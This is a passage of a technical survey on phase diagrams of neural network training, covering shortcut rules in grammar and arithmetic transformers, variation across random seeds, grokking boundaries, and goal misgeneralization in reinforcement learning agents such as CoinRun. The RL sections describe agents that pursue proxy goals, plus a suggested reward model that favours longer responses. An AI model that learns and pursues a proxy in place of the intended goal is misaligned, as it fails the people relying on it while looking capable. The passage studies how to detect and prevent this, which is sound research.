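The starting points in the main experiment gave the student a large advantage because they used the teacher's direction, which a real network has to learn. When Cui and colleagues started from random weights with d = 100, some runs reached the positional minimum and others the semantic one. In larger models, fewer runs reached the semantic minimum than the positional one, and a considerable number reached neither. The threshold α_c therefore marks where the semantic solution becomes the best one, but training may not start to find it there.

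*Asymptotics of SGD in Sequence-Single Index Models and Single-Layer Attention Networks* (2025) finds that a related attention layer trains in two stages. The weights first escape from the starting region, where they carry almost no information about the target, and then align with the target direction. Sentence length and the position markers affect how fast this happens. The analysis uses the loss averaged over all possible inputs, whereas α_c comes from the loss on a finite training set, so the two results cannot yet be combined to predict where a randomly started student will end up.

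### Two rules for forming a question

In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained transformers to turn statements into questions and studied a shortcut that held-out accuracy cannot detect. English speakers turn "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" by moving the main auxiliary verb to the front. This rule is called hierarchical because finding the main auxiliary requires the grammatical structure of the sentence. The shortcut is a simpler word-order rule that moves whichever auxiliary comes first, which gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"

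In all the training questions, the first auxiliary was also the main one, so both rules gave the right answer. The same was true of the held-out questions. To tell the rules apart, the researchers used sentences like the one about the unicorn, on which the hierarchical rule scores 100% and the word-order rule 0%.

Half of the 100,000 training examples were statements that the network only had to repeat, and these could contain structures that would have revealed the answer in a question. Some statements were centre-embedded, with a clause between the subject and its verb, like "who doesn't sing" in the example. Others were right-branching, with any extra clause at the end. A network can usually predict the verb in a right-branching sentence from the word just before it, but in a centre-embedded sentence it has to keep track of a subject several words back.

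Qin and colleagues varied the mix of these two types and trained 50 networks with different random seeds on each mix. A seed sets the starting weights and the order of the examples.

| Statements to repeat | Result on the disambiguating test |
|---|---|
| All centre-embedded | Strong preference for the hierarchical rule |
| 99% centre-embedded, 1% right-branching | Hierarchical rule much less likely |
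| 90% centre-embedded, 10% right-branching | Stable runs split between 0% and 100% |
| 1% centre-embedded, 99% right-branching | Word-order rule, with accuracy at 0% |
| All right-branching | Neither rule, with accuracy near 25% |

Changing 1% of one half of the training data was enough to alter the outcome at either end of the range. The last row is surprising because purely right-branching data should give the clearest case of the word-order rule. Qin and colleagues' explanation is that right-branching sentences differ little in structure, and the network needs some variety to learn any general rule.

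The researchers tested this by varying the number of distinct syntax trees, the grammatical structures that remain when the words are removed. With 50,000 centre-embedded statements built from fewer than five trees, networks memorized. With at least 50 trees, they reliably learned the hierarchical rule. Between about 5 and 20 trees, training was unstable. In the mix with 99% right-branching statements, increasing the diversity of trees in the remaining 1% again took networks from memorization through instability to a general rule, but this time they learned the word-order rule. Networks therefore needed diverse trees to learn a general rule, and which rule they learned depended on the mix of statements.

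Memorization here means learning sentence patterns rather than storing individual questions, and the networks' accuracy on new questions of the familiar kind stayed high. A network that had seen only one centre-embedded tree applied the hierarchical rule to sentences with that tree or a similar one, but its accuracy fell to about 25% on very different trees. On a map of training and held-out accuracy, this network would fall in the same region as one that learned the word-order rule and one that learned the hierarchical rule.

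### When random seeds disagree

Many runs never settled on a rule. Qin and colleagues saved each network every 2,000 steps and averaged the absolute change in its disambiguating accuracy from one save to the next. This average would be 0.6 for a run that alternated between 20% and 80%, and zero for a run that stayed at 0% or 100%. In the experiments on data mix, the stable runs all ended near 0% or 100%, while the unstable ones ended in between, at a value that depended on when training stopped. Accuracy on ordinary held-out questions was steady throughout, so it did not reveal the instability.

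On the original dataset, all networks followed the word-order rule when the training loss first levelled off. Some later moved to the hierarchical rule, often after large swings in accuracy. The order of learning was similar in the XOR task, where the cue came first, but here the shortcut gave the right answer to every training question.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) repeated the grammar experiment with 80 seeds per setting and twice as many training steps. With 10% centre-embedded statements, some runs scored 0% and others between 80% and 100%. Even with only centre-embedded statements, some runs ended up following the word-order rule.

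A map that gives each point a single label cannot represent such results. Suppose that 30% of runs at some setting learn the hierarchical rule. A researcher who trains one network there has a 30% chance of colouring the cell "hierarchical". With three networks and a majority vote the chance is still 22%, and neighbouring cells can get different colours by luck alone. If p is the true share of runs with a given outcome, the estimate from n runs has a standard error of

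√(p(1 − p) / n).

For p = 0.3, the standard error is 0.26 with three runs and 0.05 with 80. Rare outcomes are even harder to estimate. If 12 out of 12 runs succeed, the true failure rate could be as high as 22% at the 95% confidence level.

The average accuracy does not solve the problem either, because an average of 70% could mean that every network follows the hierarchical rule on 70% of sentences, or that 70% of the networks always follow it and the rest never do. Zhao and colleagues found examples of both patterns. When 90% of the statements were centre-embedded, three-layer networks clustered around 70%, apparently because they were too small to learn either rule fully. Six-layer networks mostly scored 100%, and some scored 0%. Someone using one of these networks would face a different risk in each case.

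Estimating the probability of each outcome also shows whether a sharp border reflects a sudden change. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 seeds for each network size. As the networks grew, the most common accuracy jumped from low to high, but the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually. A map of the most common outcome would therefore have a sharp border where the probabilities change smoothly. The share of successful runs jumped only between two and three layers, where successful runs first appeared.

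In the grammar task, the loss on the disambiguating sentences also formed two clusters, and a statistical test rejected a single cluster, so the disagreement is not simply a result of scoring answers as right or wrong. The split between 0% and 100% appeared when the networks became large enough to learn a rule consistently. The disagreement therefore does not necessarily fade in larger networks, although it would at an equilibrium transition that sharpens with size.

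Similar splits can occur in pretrained language models. Zhao and colleagues reset the last attention layer and the output layer of a model with 0.5 billion weights, then trained 80 copies on a mix of news and multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 10% of the mix, some copies never learned to answer in the required format, while others scored at least 25%, the level of random guessing. When questions made up more than 20%, or the model was three times the size, all the copies learned the format. A single run would have been just as misleading here, although we can learn little about shortcuts from this experiment because it tested only whether the copies learned one skill.

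For the grammar task, a useful diagram would show, at each point, at least the share of runs that follow the hierarchical rule, the share that follow the word-order rule, and the share that follow neither consistently. It would also show when training stopped, because an unstable run may change category with more training.

### Composing operations or assuming symmetry

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Initialization is Critical to Whether Transformers Fit Composite Functions*, kept the data fixed and varied the network's starting weights and depth. Each input contained a number followed by two symbols, each of which stood for an operation:

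- 1 means add 5
- 2 means add 1
- 3 means subtract 2
- 4 means subtract 8

The network had to apply both operations in turn. For example, 23 followed by 1 and 2 gives 29. In the training data, 14 of the 16 ordered pairs of symbols followed these definitions. The researchers made the pair (3, 4) an exception that subtracted 6 in total instead of 10, and they left the pair (4, 3) out of training.

Given 50 followed by 4 and 3, a network that has learned the operations answers 40, while one that has learned that order does not matter copies the exception and answers 44. Symmetry is reasonable to learn from these data, since adding 5 and then 1 gives the same result as adding 1 and then 5. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the missing pair has no natural correct answer. Composition counts as the intended rule only because they want to know whether a network can infer the separate operations.

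Their phase diagram covers networks with two to six layers. The other axis is an initialization rate γ, where the starting weights of a layer with D inputs have a standard deviation of

1 / D^γ.

A larger γ means smaller weights. With 400 inputs, their standard deviation is 0.17 at γ = 0.3 and 0.015 at γ = 0.7.

Small starting weights led to composition and larger ones to the symmetric answer. Deep networks with very large starting weights did badly even on new examples of the pairs they had trained on. Held-out accuracy on familiar pairs would reveal this failure but would not distinguish composition from symmetry.

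The two kinds of network also combined their inputs in a different order. In the symmetric networks, the first layer combined the two symbols, and the networks gave (3, 4) and (4, 3) almost the same internal representation. The second layer then brought in the number. In the composing networks, the first layer combined the number with each symbol separately, and the second layer merged the results. Zhang and colleagues attribute the effect of initialization to the complexity of the two solutions. A network with small weights has to build up its capacity during training, so it tends to find a solution that needs little capacity. Composition requires four operations and one stored exception, whereas the symmetric solution requires a separate mapping for each of ten unordered pairs.

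The diagram hides any disagreement between runs. For each seed, the researchers trained networks at nine learning rates and kept the highest accuracy for each of the two answers separately, then averaged over three seeds. If every run had an independent 30% chance of learning to compose, at least one of the nine would do so 96% of the time. The diagram therefore shows where some learning rate leads to composition, though composition may be far from typical there.

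*Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning-Based Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a follow-up without the planted exception, in which both orders of the pair were held out of training. Networks with large starting weights failed even on new examples of familiar pairs. With smaller starting weights, they succeeded on those but failed on the held-out pairs, and with still smaller ones they succeeded on both. In part of the middle phase, networks mostly gave the same wrong answer for both orders of the held-out pair. They respected symmetry without having learned the operations, so checking that a network gives the same answer for both orders cannot establish that it composes.

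The 2024 experiments also included language tasks, one of which required translating sentences into a formal description of their meaning. Networks with small starting weights and strong weight decay did clearly better on new combinations in this task than networks with large starting weights and weak decay, although both scored over 99% on ordinary held-out sentences. The researchers changed both settings together, so this comparison does not show how much the size of the starting weights contributed.

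### Smaller starting weights are not always better

Ali (2026), in *Critical Windows of Complexity Control*, found a limit to the advice to start small. The task again applied two operations in turn, but each was a random rearrangement of 16 symbols. The order of such operations usually matters, so a symmetric shortcut would not fit the training data. The alternative to composing the operations was to memorize the result for each pair. The networks were trained on 45 of the 64 pairs and tested on the other 19.

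Composition was most reliable at moderate starting weights on a map of starting weights and weight decay with three seeds per cell. Ali then trained 12 networks at each of several scales. At the largest scale, all 12 scored at least 84% on the new pairs. At the smallest, about half that size, only eight scored above 50%, and the other four stayed between 18% and 27%. Some networks with small starting weights reached 99%, so networks could still learn the solution from small starting weights, but it was harder to find.

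For layers with 64 inputs, Ali's scales correspond to values of γ between about 0.48 and 0.67, within the range that Zhang and colleagues covered. But the two studies differ in task, network size and length of training. Ali stopped at 20,000 updates, while the settings that Zhang and colleagues report amount to more than 90,000. Small starting weights slow the early stages of learning, so some of the failed runs might succeed with more training. However, Ali estimates from a simplified linear model that 20,000 updates should have been enough.

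The timing of weight decay also mattered. When Ali applied it only during the first 5,000 updates, accuracy on new pairs was 15%, the same as with no weight decay. Applying it from update 400 to update 5,400 gave 93%. Ali explains the gap by saying that early weight decay has no effect, because it shrinks the memorizing and composing parts of the network equally. But both schedules include updates 400 to 5,000, so early decay having no effect cannot explain the difference. Strong decay in the first few hundred updates may do lasting damage. This would fit Ali's map, where constant decay of about the same strength also prevented composition at this scale.

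### What moves each boundary

In the model of Cui and colleagues, more data changes the training loss so that a different minimum becomes the lowest. Starting weights affect only which solution training reaches, not the loss of any solution. Comparing the losses of two minima, as Cui and colleagues do, could therefore never produce the diagram of Zhang and colleagues.

In the grammar task, both rules give the same answer to every training question, so the questions cannot favour either one. The statements still affect which rule the network learns, even though it only has to repeat them, presumably because it uses some of the same machinery for both tasks. The boundary is therefore hard to predict from the questions alone. A designer who checked that the training questions were correct and varied would have no reason to suspect that 500 of the 50,000 other sentences could determine which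 rule the network learns.

More data does not always have the effect it has in Cui and colleagues' model, where the sentences are random and independent, so each one adds information about the teacher's direction. Qin and colleagues kept the number of examples constant and still moved networks from memorization to a rule by adding syntax trees. The number of examples is a poor measure of what the data contain, as it is with mirrored pairs in modular addition.

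None of the three original diagrams varies the amount of data, the mix and the starting weights together, so each shows a boundary only for particular values of the settings held fixed. Those values can matter a lot, since Cui and colleagues found that networks with the same amount of data and the same teacher reached different minima from different random starts.

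## Reinforcement learning agents that learn a proxy goal

The transformers that learned grammar and arithmetic were trained on correct answers. In reinforcement learning, a network called the agent instead chooses actions and receives a numerical reward, and training makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. The agent's rule for choosing actions is called its policy. Two policies can earn the same reward throughout training but take the agent to different places in a new environment.

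Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define goal misgeneralization as a failure in which an agent still acts capably in a new environment but earns little reward, apparently because it is optimizing something else. An agent that gets stuck or moves at random has a capability failure instead. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, extend the idea beyond reinforcement learning and also require that the model be able to achieve the intended goal in the new setting. In both accounts the training reward is correct, so checking it for mistakes would not reveal the problem.

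### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a video game with computer-generated levels. The agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent generally ran past it to the end. New levels with the coin in its usual place would not have exposed this, because an agent that runs to the end also reaches the coin. Held-out accuracy fails to expose a shortcut for the same reason, since the shortcut and the intended rule give the same answers on the held-out data.

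The researchers then trained agents with the coin placed randomly in a growing share of levels. Doing this in 2% of levels greatly reduced the failures, and larger shares reduced them further. A commenter on *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), an earlier account of the experiment, estimated from the graph that 2% cut the failures to a third, and noticed that capability failures became more common. Even the agents that had never seen a moved coin did not ignore it entirely, since they missed it less often than they would have missed an invisible one.

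How far the coin moves during training matters, as well as how often. The web page *Coinrun videos* shows an agent that trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level and then collected it wherever it was. But Langosco and colleagues found a less encouraging result in a maze where a mouse looks for cheese. They varied the size of the region where the cheese could appear, and the agent kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

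The situations that separate a proxy from the intended goal can also arise only late in an episode. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples while monsters chased it. It could also pick up shields, which destroy monsters on contact but earn no reward. An agent trained on 25-step episodes almost always had monsters around, and in longer episodes it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone. An agent trained on 100-step episodes switched to apples, as intended. Episode length is therefore a control parameter, because it determines how much experience the agent gets without monsters.

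Establishing which proxy an agent has learned is harder. In CoinRun, the agent's behaviour fit both "move right" and "go to the end wall" until Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent then passed through the wall in all 114 trials in which it reached it, which fits "move right". But the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall, so it had learned a different proxy from the part that chooses actions.

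### Training on the levels with the most regret

Adding 2% of separating levels is easy when the designer already knows about the proxy. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies a method that uses regret to search for such levels automatically. Regret is the best expected return possible in a level minus the current policy's expected return. (The return is the total reward in an episode, with later rewards usually counting for less.) A policy that runs to the same corner wherever the cheese is has zero regret in a level with the cheese in that corner, and high regret in a level with the cheese elsewhere.

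Standard training maximizes the average return over a fixed mix of levels. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and the proxy and the intended goal require different behavior in 1% of levels. A policy that follows the proxy perfectly loses at most 0.01 on average, even if it earns nothing in those levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if the share of such levels is at most ε, and training accepts any policy within ε of the best average return, then it accepts a policy that follows the proxy.

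Minimax-regret training instead minimizes

the largest regret that any mix of levels can produce.

For a policy that follows the proxy, the worst mix consists entirely of separating levels, so a regret of 0.01 rises to as much as 1. Because the policy can observe the whole level, some policy is optimal in every level and has a worst-case regret of zero. Any policy with a worst-case regret of at most ε therefore loses at most ε in every level, however rare that level was in the original mix.

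Real training only approximates this. The researchers used algorithms that estimate the regret of many levels, keep those with the highest estimates and train the agent on them more often. They compared these with standard training in three grid-based games, varying the share of levels that separate the goals from 0.001% to 10%, with additional runs at 0% and 100%. The order parameter was the average return in such levels.

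With standard training, agents followed the proxy until the share of separating levels reached about 10% in two of the games and about 1% in the third. In the game where the cheese was usually in a corner, agents trained with any of the regret-based methods learned the intended goal at 1%, and some methods worked at lower shares. The most flexible method, which also edits levels to make new ones, worked in every game at every share above zero when the researchers gave it the exact regret. It also worked at 0% when the edits could move the cheese.

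This method did worse than standard training in a game about collecting keys and opening chests when the exact regret was unavailable. The algorithm had to estimate the best possible return from the highest return the agent had achieved in each level. If a level has three chests but the agent has never opened more than one, the estimated regret is close to zero whenever the agent opens one. The level then looks mastered, and the algorithm stops choosing it. The method also needs the reward to be correct in the rare levels, where designers may not have checked it carefully.

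The theorem about standard training shows only that a proxy policy can be good enough, not that training will find it. The experiments found different thresholds for different games but do not explain why each threshold lies where it does. Explaining that requires a theory that compares the two policies on something other than reward.

### Weighing regret against complexity

In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) compare policies by their complexity. They extend singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for models, such as neural networks, in which many weight settings compute the same function.

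The theory describes Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner does not adjust a single network. It starts with a probability distribution over all possible weight settings, the prior, and updates it as data arrive. The updated distribution is the posterior. In the version for reinforcement learning, the posterior probability of a weight setting w after n episodes is proportional to

prior(w) × exp(−n × G(w)),

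where G(w) is the regret of the policy with those weights, averaged over the training levels and estimated from the episodes.

A policy's total probability depends on its regret and on how many weight settings perform almost equally well. The local learning coefficient, λ, measures the second factor. Near a solution, the volume of weight settings whose regret exceeds the solution's by less than ε shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ as ε approaches zero.

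Suppose a network has two weights, a and b, and the extra regret is a² + b². The settings with extra regret of at most ε form a disc of area πε, so cutting ε by a factor of 100 cuts the area by the same factor, and λ = 1. If b has no effect and the extra regret is only a², the settings form a strip of width 2√ε. The same cut in ε shrinks the strip by a factor of only 10, and λ = ½. A solution with a lower λ is simpler in the sense that fewer features of the weights have to be exactly right.

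After n episodes, a setting whose regret is much more than 1/n above the solution's has almost no weight in the posterior. The settings that still count have a volume of about (1/n)^λ, so the total probability of the region is roughly exp(−nG) × n^−λ. Taking the logarithm and changing the sign gives the free energy,

F = nG + λ ln n.

The posterior concentrates where F is lowest. Each episode adds to the regret term in F, while the complexity term grows only with the logarithm of n.

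As an example, compare a simple policy with regret 0.1 and complexity 2 to an optimal policy with regret 0 and complexity 10. Their free energies are equal when

0.1n + 2 ln n = 10 ln n,

which gives n ≈ 500. The simple policy has the lower free energy before that point and the optimal one after it. The switch is fairly sharp. At 450 episodes the odds are about 48 to 1 in favour of the simple policy, and at 550 they are about 92 to 1 against it, ignoring smaller terms in the formula.

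These numbers depend on the scale of the reward. If every reward were ten times larger, the regret would be 1 instead of 0.1 and the switch would come at about 26 episodes, although the same policy would still be optimal. The formula is therefore more useful for showing how a boundary moves than for predicting the number of episodes.

### Three stages in a gridworld

To test the theory, Elliott and colleagues simplified the cheese game to an empty 11-by-11 grid. In a fraction q of training episodes, the cheese was on a random square, and in the rest it was in the top-left corner. The grid is small enough for them to calculate the regret exactly. They estimated λ by adding noise to training near the current weights and measuring how much the regret rose.

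Many agents went through three stages, with long plateaus and quick changes in between. The table gives the average estimate of λ across 25 networks with q = 0.6.

| Stage | What the agent does | Estimated λ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left at random, wherever the cheese is | 28 |
| 2 | Takes a shortest path to the corner, through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 |
| 3 | Takes a shortest path to the cheese | 329 |

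Regret fell and λ rose at each change, a pattern the researchers call opposing staircases. The estimates varied considerably between networks in the later stages, with standard deviations of 47 and 85. Within the third stage, λ gradually declined while behaviour stayed nearly the same, so the networks kept moving to simpler implementations of the optimal policy.

An agent in the second stage follows a proxy. If training stops there, the agent goes to the corner even though the cheese was on a random square in 60% of its episodes. With more training, it would have learned to go to the cheese. If q is zero, going to the corner is already optimal, so training never rewards the agent for changing.

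Timing is a more demanding test, and the results are mixed. For the agents that reached the second stage, the number of updates this took closely followed

−180 + 688q + 15 / (1 − γ),

where γ is the discount factor, the share of its value that a reward keeps with each step of delay. Raising γ from 0.97 to 0.98 at q = 0.6 delays the change from about 740 updates to 990. This agrees with the theory, because an agent in the first stage wastes moves by bumping into walls, and wasted moves cost less when γ is high. However, Elliott and colleagues also argue that a larger q gives the agent more incentive to leave the first stage, yet in their fitted formula a larger q delays the move to the second. Differences in regret alone therefore do not predict when these agents switch.

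### A boundary for shortcuts

Applying the free-energy formula to two idealized policies also suggests where a boundary between a shortcut and the intended rule might lie. This calculation is an illustration, and nobody has measured the boundary in trained networks.

If both policies have zero regret in training, as in CoinRun when the coin is always at the end, the regret terms vanish and only λ ln n remains. The simpler policy then has the lower free energy for every n, and its advantage grows with more data. If the policies differ in complexity λ by 8, the odds in favour of the simpler one are proportional to n⁸, so doubling the data multiplies them by 256. The agent learns the intended goal only if the policy that pursues it is the simpler one.

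Now suppose that a share p of the levels separates the two policies, and that the shortcut has regret r in those levels and zero elsewhere. Its average regret is pr. If the intended policy has zero regret and is more complex by Δλ, the free energies are equal when

p = Δλ × ln(n) / (n × r).

The table gives this boundary for Δλ = 8 and r = 1.

| Training episodes (n) | Share of separating levels at the boundary (p) | Separating episodes in training |
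|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5.5% | 55 |
| 10,000 | 0.74% | 74 |
| 100,000 | 0.092% | 92 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.011% | 111 |

The required share of separating episodes is almost inversely proportional to the amount of data, and the required number only doubles as training grows a thousandfold. On this account, whether the agent learns the intended goal depends roughly on how many times it meets a situation in which the shortcut fails. Regret-based training can therefore cross the boundary without more data by raising the share of separating levels. With 10,000 episodes, an increase from 0.1% to 1% would be enough.

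The available experiments give only weak support for this boundary. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that much longer training made standard agents in one game slightly more robust to rare separating levels. The formula implies an effect in the same direction, but a large one.

Elliott and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the same trade-off could explain some failures in language models. For example, a reward model trained on human preferences might learn the rule "longer responses are better" because it is simpler than judging quality and fits the preferences nearly as well.

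### From Bayesian learning to gradient descent

The main objection is that nobody trains agents by Bayesian learning. A posterior assigns probability to all weight settings at once, whereas gradient descent starts at one point and moves in small steps. Gradient descent can miss a solution with lower free energy because no easy path leads there. For example, the attention layers of Cui and colleagues often failed to reach the better minimum from random weights. Gradient descent can also favour a cue because large margins suppress the harder feature, an effect that the free energy does not include. Levine (2026) notes in *Math for AI Safety*, a survey of open problems for mathematicians, that the theory is exact only for Bayesian learning. Elliott and colleagues describe the precise link to gradient descent as an open problem.

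In reply, they point to the opposing staircases, which they predicted from the theory and then found in agents trained by gradient descent. They also cite earlier studies in which λ rose as small autoencoders and transformers suddenly improved. Levine adds that other researchers have derived stochastic gradient descent as an approximation to a Bayesian update rule.

This evidence makes the analogy plausible, but it does not show that the free energy is the cause. Any process that learns easy behaviour before harder behaviour could produce falling regret and rising complexity. A stronger test would use the measured regret and λ of two stages to predict when an agent switches between them. Elliott and colleagues instead fitted the timing of one switch to the training settings.

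The definition of λ assumes a local minimum, where no small change to the weights lowers the regret, but an agent on a plateau may be at a saddle point, where some small changes do lower it. Levine lists finding the right measure of complexity at saddle points as an open problem, to be studied first in networks simple enough to solve exactly.

Another problem on the list is a one-dimensional version of CoinRun. A two-layer network learns to imitate optimal play, with the coin placed randomly in a small share of episodes. The task is to calculate the probability that the network moves right when reaching the coin requires a different action, given that share, the network's width and its input format. For linear policies, the answer is known and depends on the input format but not on the starting weights. For networks of finite width, the problem was still open in September 2026, even with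 two hidden neurons and a coin that is never placed randomly. A solution would be a phase diagram of the kind that the CoinRun experiments sample at a few points.

Levine points out that nothing in the theory implies that the selected solution is the intended one rather than a shortcut. Proving that gradient descent minimizes free energy would not change this.

### Turning down the cost of errors

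Researchers can also use the trade-off to examine a network that has already trained. They multiply the regret or loss in the posterior by a number β, so that a weight setting has probability proportional to

prior(w) × exp(−β × n × G(w)).

Lowering β is called tempering. It reduces the penalty for errors, so the posterior is roughly what it would be after only βn episodes. In the example with a switch at 500 episodes, a learner with 1,000 episodes favours the optimal policy at β = 1, but goes back to favouring the simple policy when β falls below about 0.5.

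In *The generalization phase diagram*, Dmitry Vaintrob argues that tempering can reveal a range of behaviour between memorization and generalization. French, for example, has regular and irregular verbs. Both kinds occur in the training data and in held-out data, so comparing training accuracy with held-out accuracy does not show which parts of a model are general and which are closer to memorized exceptions.

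Vaintrob's diagram plots the size of the smallest program that performs a task against the error allowed. In one example, the input is a string of ten letters from an alphabet of 100, and the answer is 1 if the string begins with any prefix on a list. The list has one prefix of one letter, 100 of two letters, 10,000 of three letters and so on. The prefixes of each length match 1% of all strings, so a program that always answers 0 is wrong 10% of the time. Storing the one-letter prefix reduces the error to 9%, storing the 100 two-letter prefixes as well reduces it to 8%, and each further percentage point takes 100 times as much memory as the last.

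The efficiency of a part of the program is the accuracy it adds divided by its complexity. As the penalty for errors falls, the least efficient parts are the first whose added accuracy no longer justifies their complexity. In the example, the long prefixes go first and the one-letter prefix last. The amount of data limits what lowering the penalty can reveal. Memorizing one of D training examples adds 1/D to the training accuracy, so memorization beats any part of the program whose efficiency is below 1/D. With a million examples, that includes all prefixes longer than three letters.

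Finding the smallest program is intractable in general, so Vaintrob proposes sampling from the tempered posterior. A follow-up post, *Memorization generalization in practice*, predicts that for simple tasks the measured learning coefficient will stay mostly flat as the temperature changes, but will shift suddenly at temperatures where the noise destroys one of the network's mechanisms.

Efficiency does not depend on what the designer intended, which is a drawback for detecting shortcuts. An agent trained with the coin moved in 1% of levels might usually run right but turn aside for a coin when it sees one. Running right earns most of the reward and requires little complexity, while turning aside adds at most 1% of the reward. If the agent implements these as separate mechanisms, tempering should remove the coin-seeking first and leave the shortcut. A disambiguating test at each value of β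 could show where this happens, but the shape of the curve alone would not be enough to identify the shortcut.

Vaintrob also acknowledges that training may be unable to find the most efficient program. Parity on many bits has a short general solution, but gradient descent cannot learn it in a reasonable time. In a large language model, the diagram would combine perhaps millions of overlapping behaviours, and no visible step would show when the model loses its irregular verbs.

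## Using phase diagrams to choose and adjust training

A phase diagram could help a designer choose settings before training. It could also help during a run, if a signal showed which region the network was heading for early enough for the designer to change the settings. Most attempts so far concern grokking, where the aim is to move a network from memorization to generalization and there is no shortcut to avoid.

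### The cost of a map

Pracher and colleagues needed 7,560 runs to map learning rate and weight decay on one small task, even with a single set of starting weights. Running every point with ten seeds would take 75,600 runs.

Most of these runs are far from any boundary, where neighbouring points give the same result. Bisection needs fewer runs. For a given weight decay, the designer trains one network at a middle learning rate, discards the half of the range that the result rules out, and repeats. Seven runs can find a border among 84 learning rates, because 2⁷ is 128. The 90 weight decays on that map would then need 630 runs, a twelfth of the full grid.

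That is a best case, because bisection assumes that the range contains only one border. At weak weight decay on this map, raising the learning rate crosses two, from memorization to grokking and then to instability. A search can also miss a narrow region. In the grammar experiment of Qin and colleagues, changing the last 1% of the statements was enough to alter the outcome, and a search that began with a few evenly spaced mixes could have missed this. One unlucky run near a border also sends the search into the wrong half.

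To account for random variation between runs, researchers can train several seeds at each of a few settings near the border and fit a curve to the share of runs that succeed. Verma (2026), in *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers*, did this for addition modulo 97, varying only the weight decay of a small transformer. The fitted boundary between memorization and generalization was at a weight decay of 0.0158, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.0109 to 0.0200. Locating this single point on the border to within a factor of about two took 210 runs.

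Stopping hopeless runs early would also save time. Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, fitted a formula for the number of steps a transformer needs to generalize on modular addition:

1.09 × 10¹⁵ × r^−7.73 + 1,443,

where r is the percentage of the table used for training. This gives about 1,500 steps for 50% and 5,600 for 30%. Under their rule, a run at other settings can stop if it has not generalized 1,000 steps after the predicted time. But they fitted the formula to settings that were known to work. A run with a lower learning rate or weaker weight decay may only be slower, as the ηλ scaling implies, and this rule would record it as memorizing.

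### From small models to larger ones

Mapping a phase diagram would take much less compute if boundaries found with small models also held for large ones. Verma compared two sizes of transformer on four arithmetic operations, then tested three other types of network on addition only. Two of these, LSTM and Mamba, process a sequence one item at a time and keep a running memory of it.

| Network | Weights | Runs that generalized | Boundary in weight decay | 95% interval |
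|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | 0.82 million | 102 of 140 | 0.0077 | 0.0056–0.0106 |
| Medium transformer | 19 million | 82 of 140 | 0.0128 | 0.0076–0.0194 |
| Mamba | 0.96 million | 46 of 70 | 0.0144 | 0.0106–0.0159 |
| LSTM | 7.68 million | 22 of 70 | 0.0365 | 0.0299–0.0473 |
| MLP | not given | 13 of 70 | 0.0511 | 0.0495–0.0591 |

The intervals for the two transformers overlap, so we can't tell from these runs whether the boundary depends on model size. It clearly differs between some types of network, and Verma advises measuring it again for each type. Even for the small transformer, the estimate was 0.0158 in the addition experiment and half that here, where Verma pooled four operations and tested fewer weight decay values.

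Strong weight decay was a clearer case of a setting that failed to transfer from a small model to a large one. At a weight decay of 1.0, the small transformer generalized reliably, but one with 85 million weights collapsed. Its attention heads, the units that work in parallel within each attention layer, all ended up with the same pattern. However, Verma used a learning rate of 0.001 at every size, and a lower one might have prevented the collapse.

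The boundary also depends on how long training lasts. Verma assumes that a network generalizes once weight decay has removed 99% of the excess size of its weights, which gives a threshold of

ln(100) / (η × κ × T),

where η is the learning rate, T is the length of training, and κ is a measured factor for how much faster the weights shrink than simple weight decay predicts. With η = 0.001, T = 20,000 and κ = 18.6, the threshold is 0.0124, which is inside the interval for addition. This is only a rough check, because κ ranged from 8 to 19 across five seeds. If the formula is right, doubling the length of training halves the threshold, so the measured boundary partly reflects the training budget. In a separate experiment, all ten unmodified runs at a weight decay of 0.015 generalized, although the fitted boundary implies that about half should have failed. Longer training could explain that.

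Networks can also lose what they have learned. Verma trained 20 networks for 20,000 epochs (passes through the training data) at weight decays between 0.1 and 2.0, and four of them had stopped generalizing by the end. A phase diagram based on shorter runs would not show this loss.

There is less evidence about whether the boundary between a shortcut and the intended rule carries over from smaller networks to larger ones. In Zhao and colleagues' grammar experiments, larger networks split between the two rules, but smaller ones learned neither fully. A phase diagram made with the smaller networks would not have shown this split.

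### Predicting the outcome from the early loss

A designer without enough compute to map a full phase diagram could still save time by predicting how a run will end. Notsawo and colleagues tried this with small transformers trained on arithmetic over a grid of learning rates and weight decays. For each run, they took the training loss over the first 400 steps, filtered out its slow trend and measured the energy of the remaining oscillations, which is essentially the sum of their squares. They compared this energy with validation accuracy after 10,000 steps. The two varied in similar ways across the grid, and the researchers concluded that early oscillations can indicate whether a network will generalize later.

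They did not turn this into a rule with a threshold, so there is no hit rate (the share of successful runs such a rule would identify) or false-alarm rate (the share of failed runs it would wrongly identify as successes). False alarms seem likely at high learning rates, which they found can strengthen oscillations without leading to generalization. Tian and colleagues' failed runs are another reason for caution, because their loss spikes were similar to those of successful runs.

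The comparison also doesn't show whether the oscillations add any information beyond the training settings, which the designer already knows. Learning rate and weight decay affect both the early loss and the final accuracy, so the two maps could look alike even if the oscillations added nothing. A better test would compare runs that differ only in their seeds.

### Watching the attention heads

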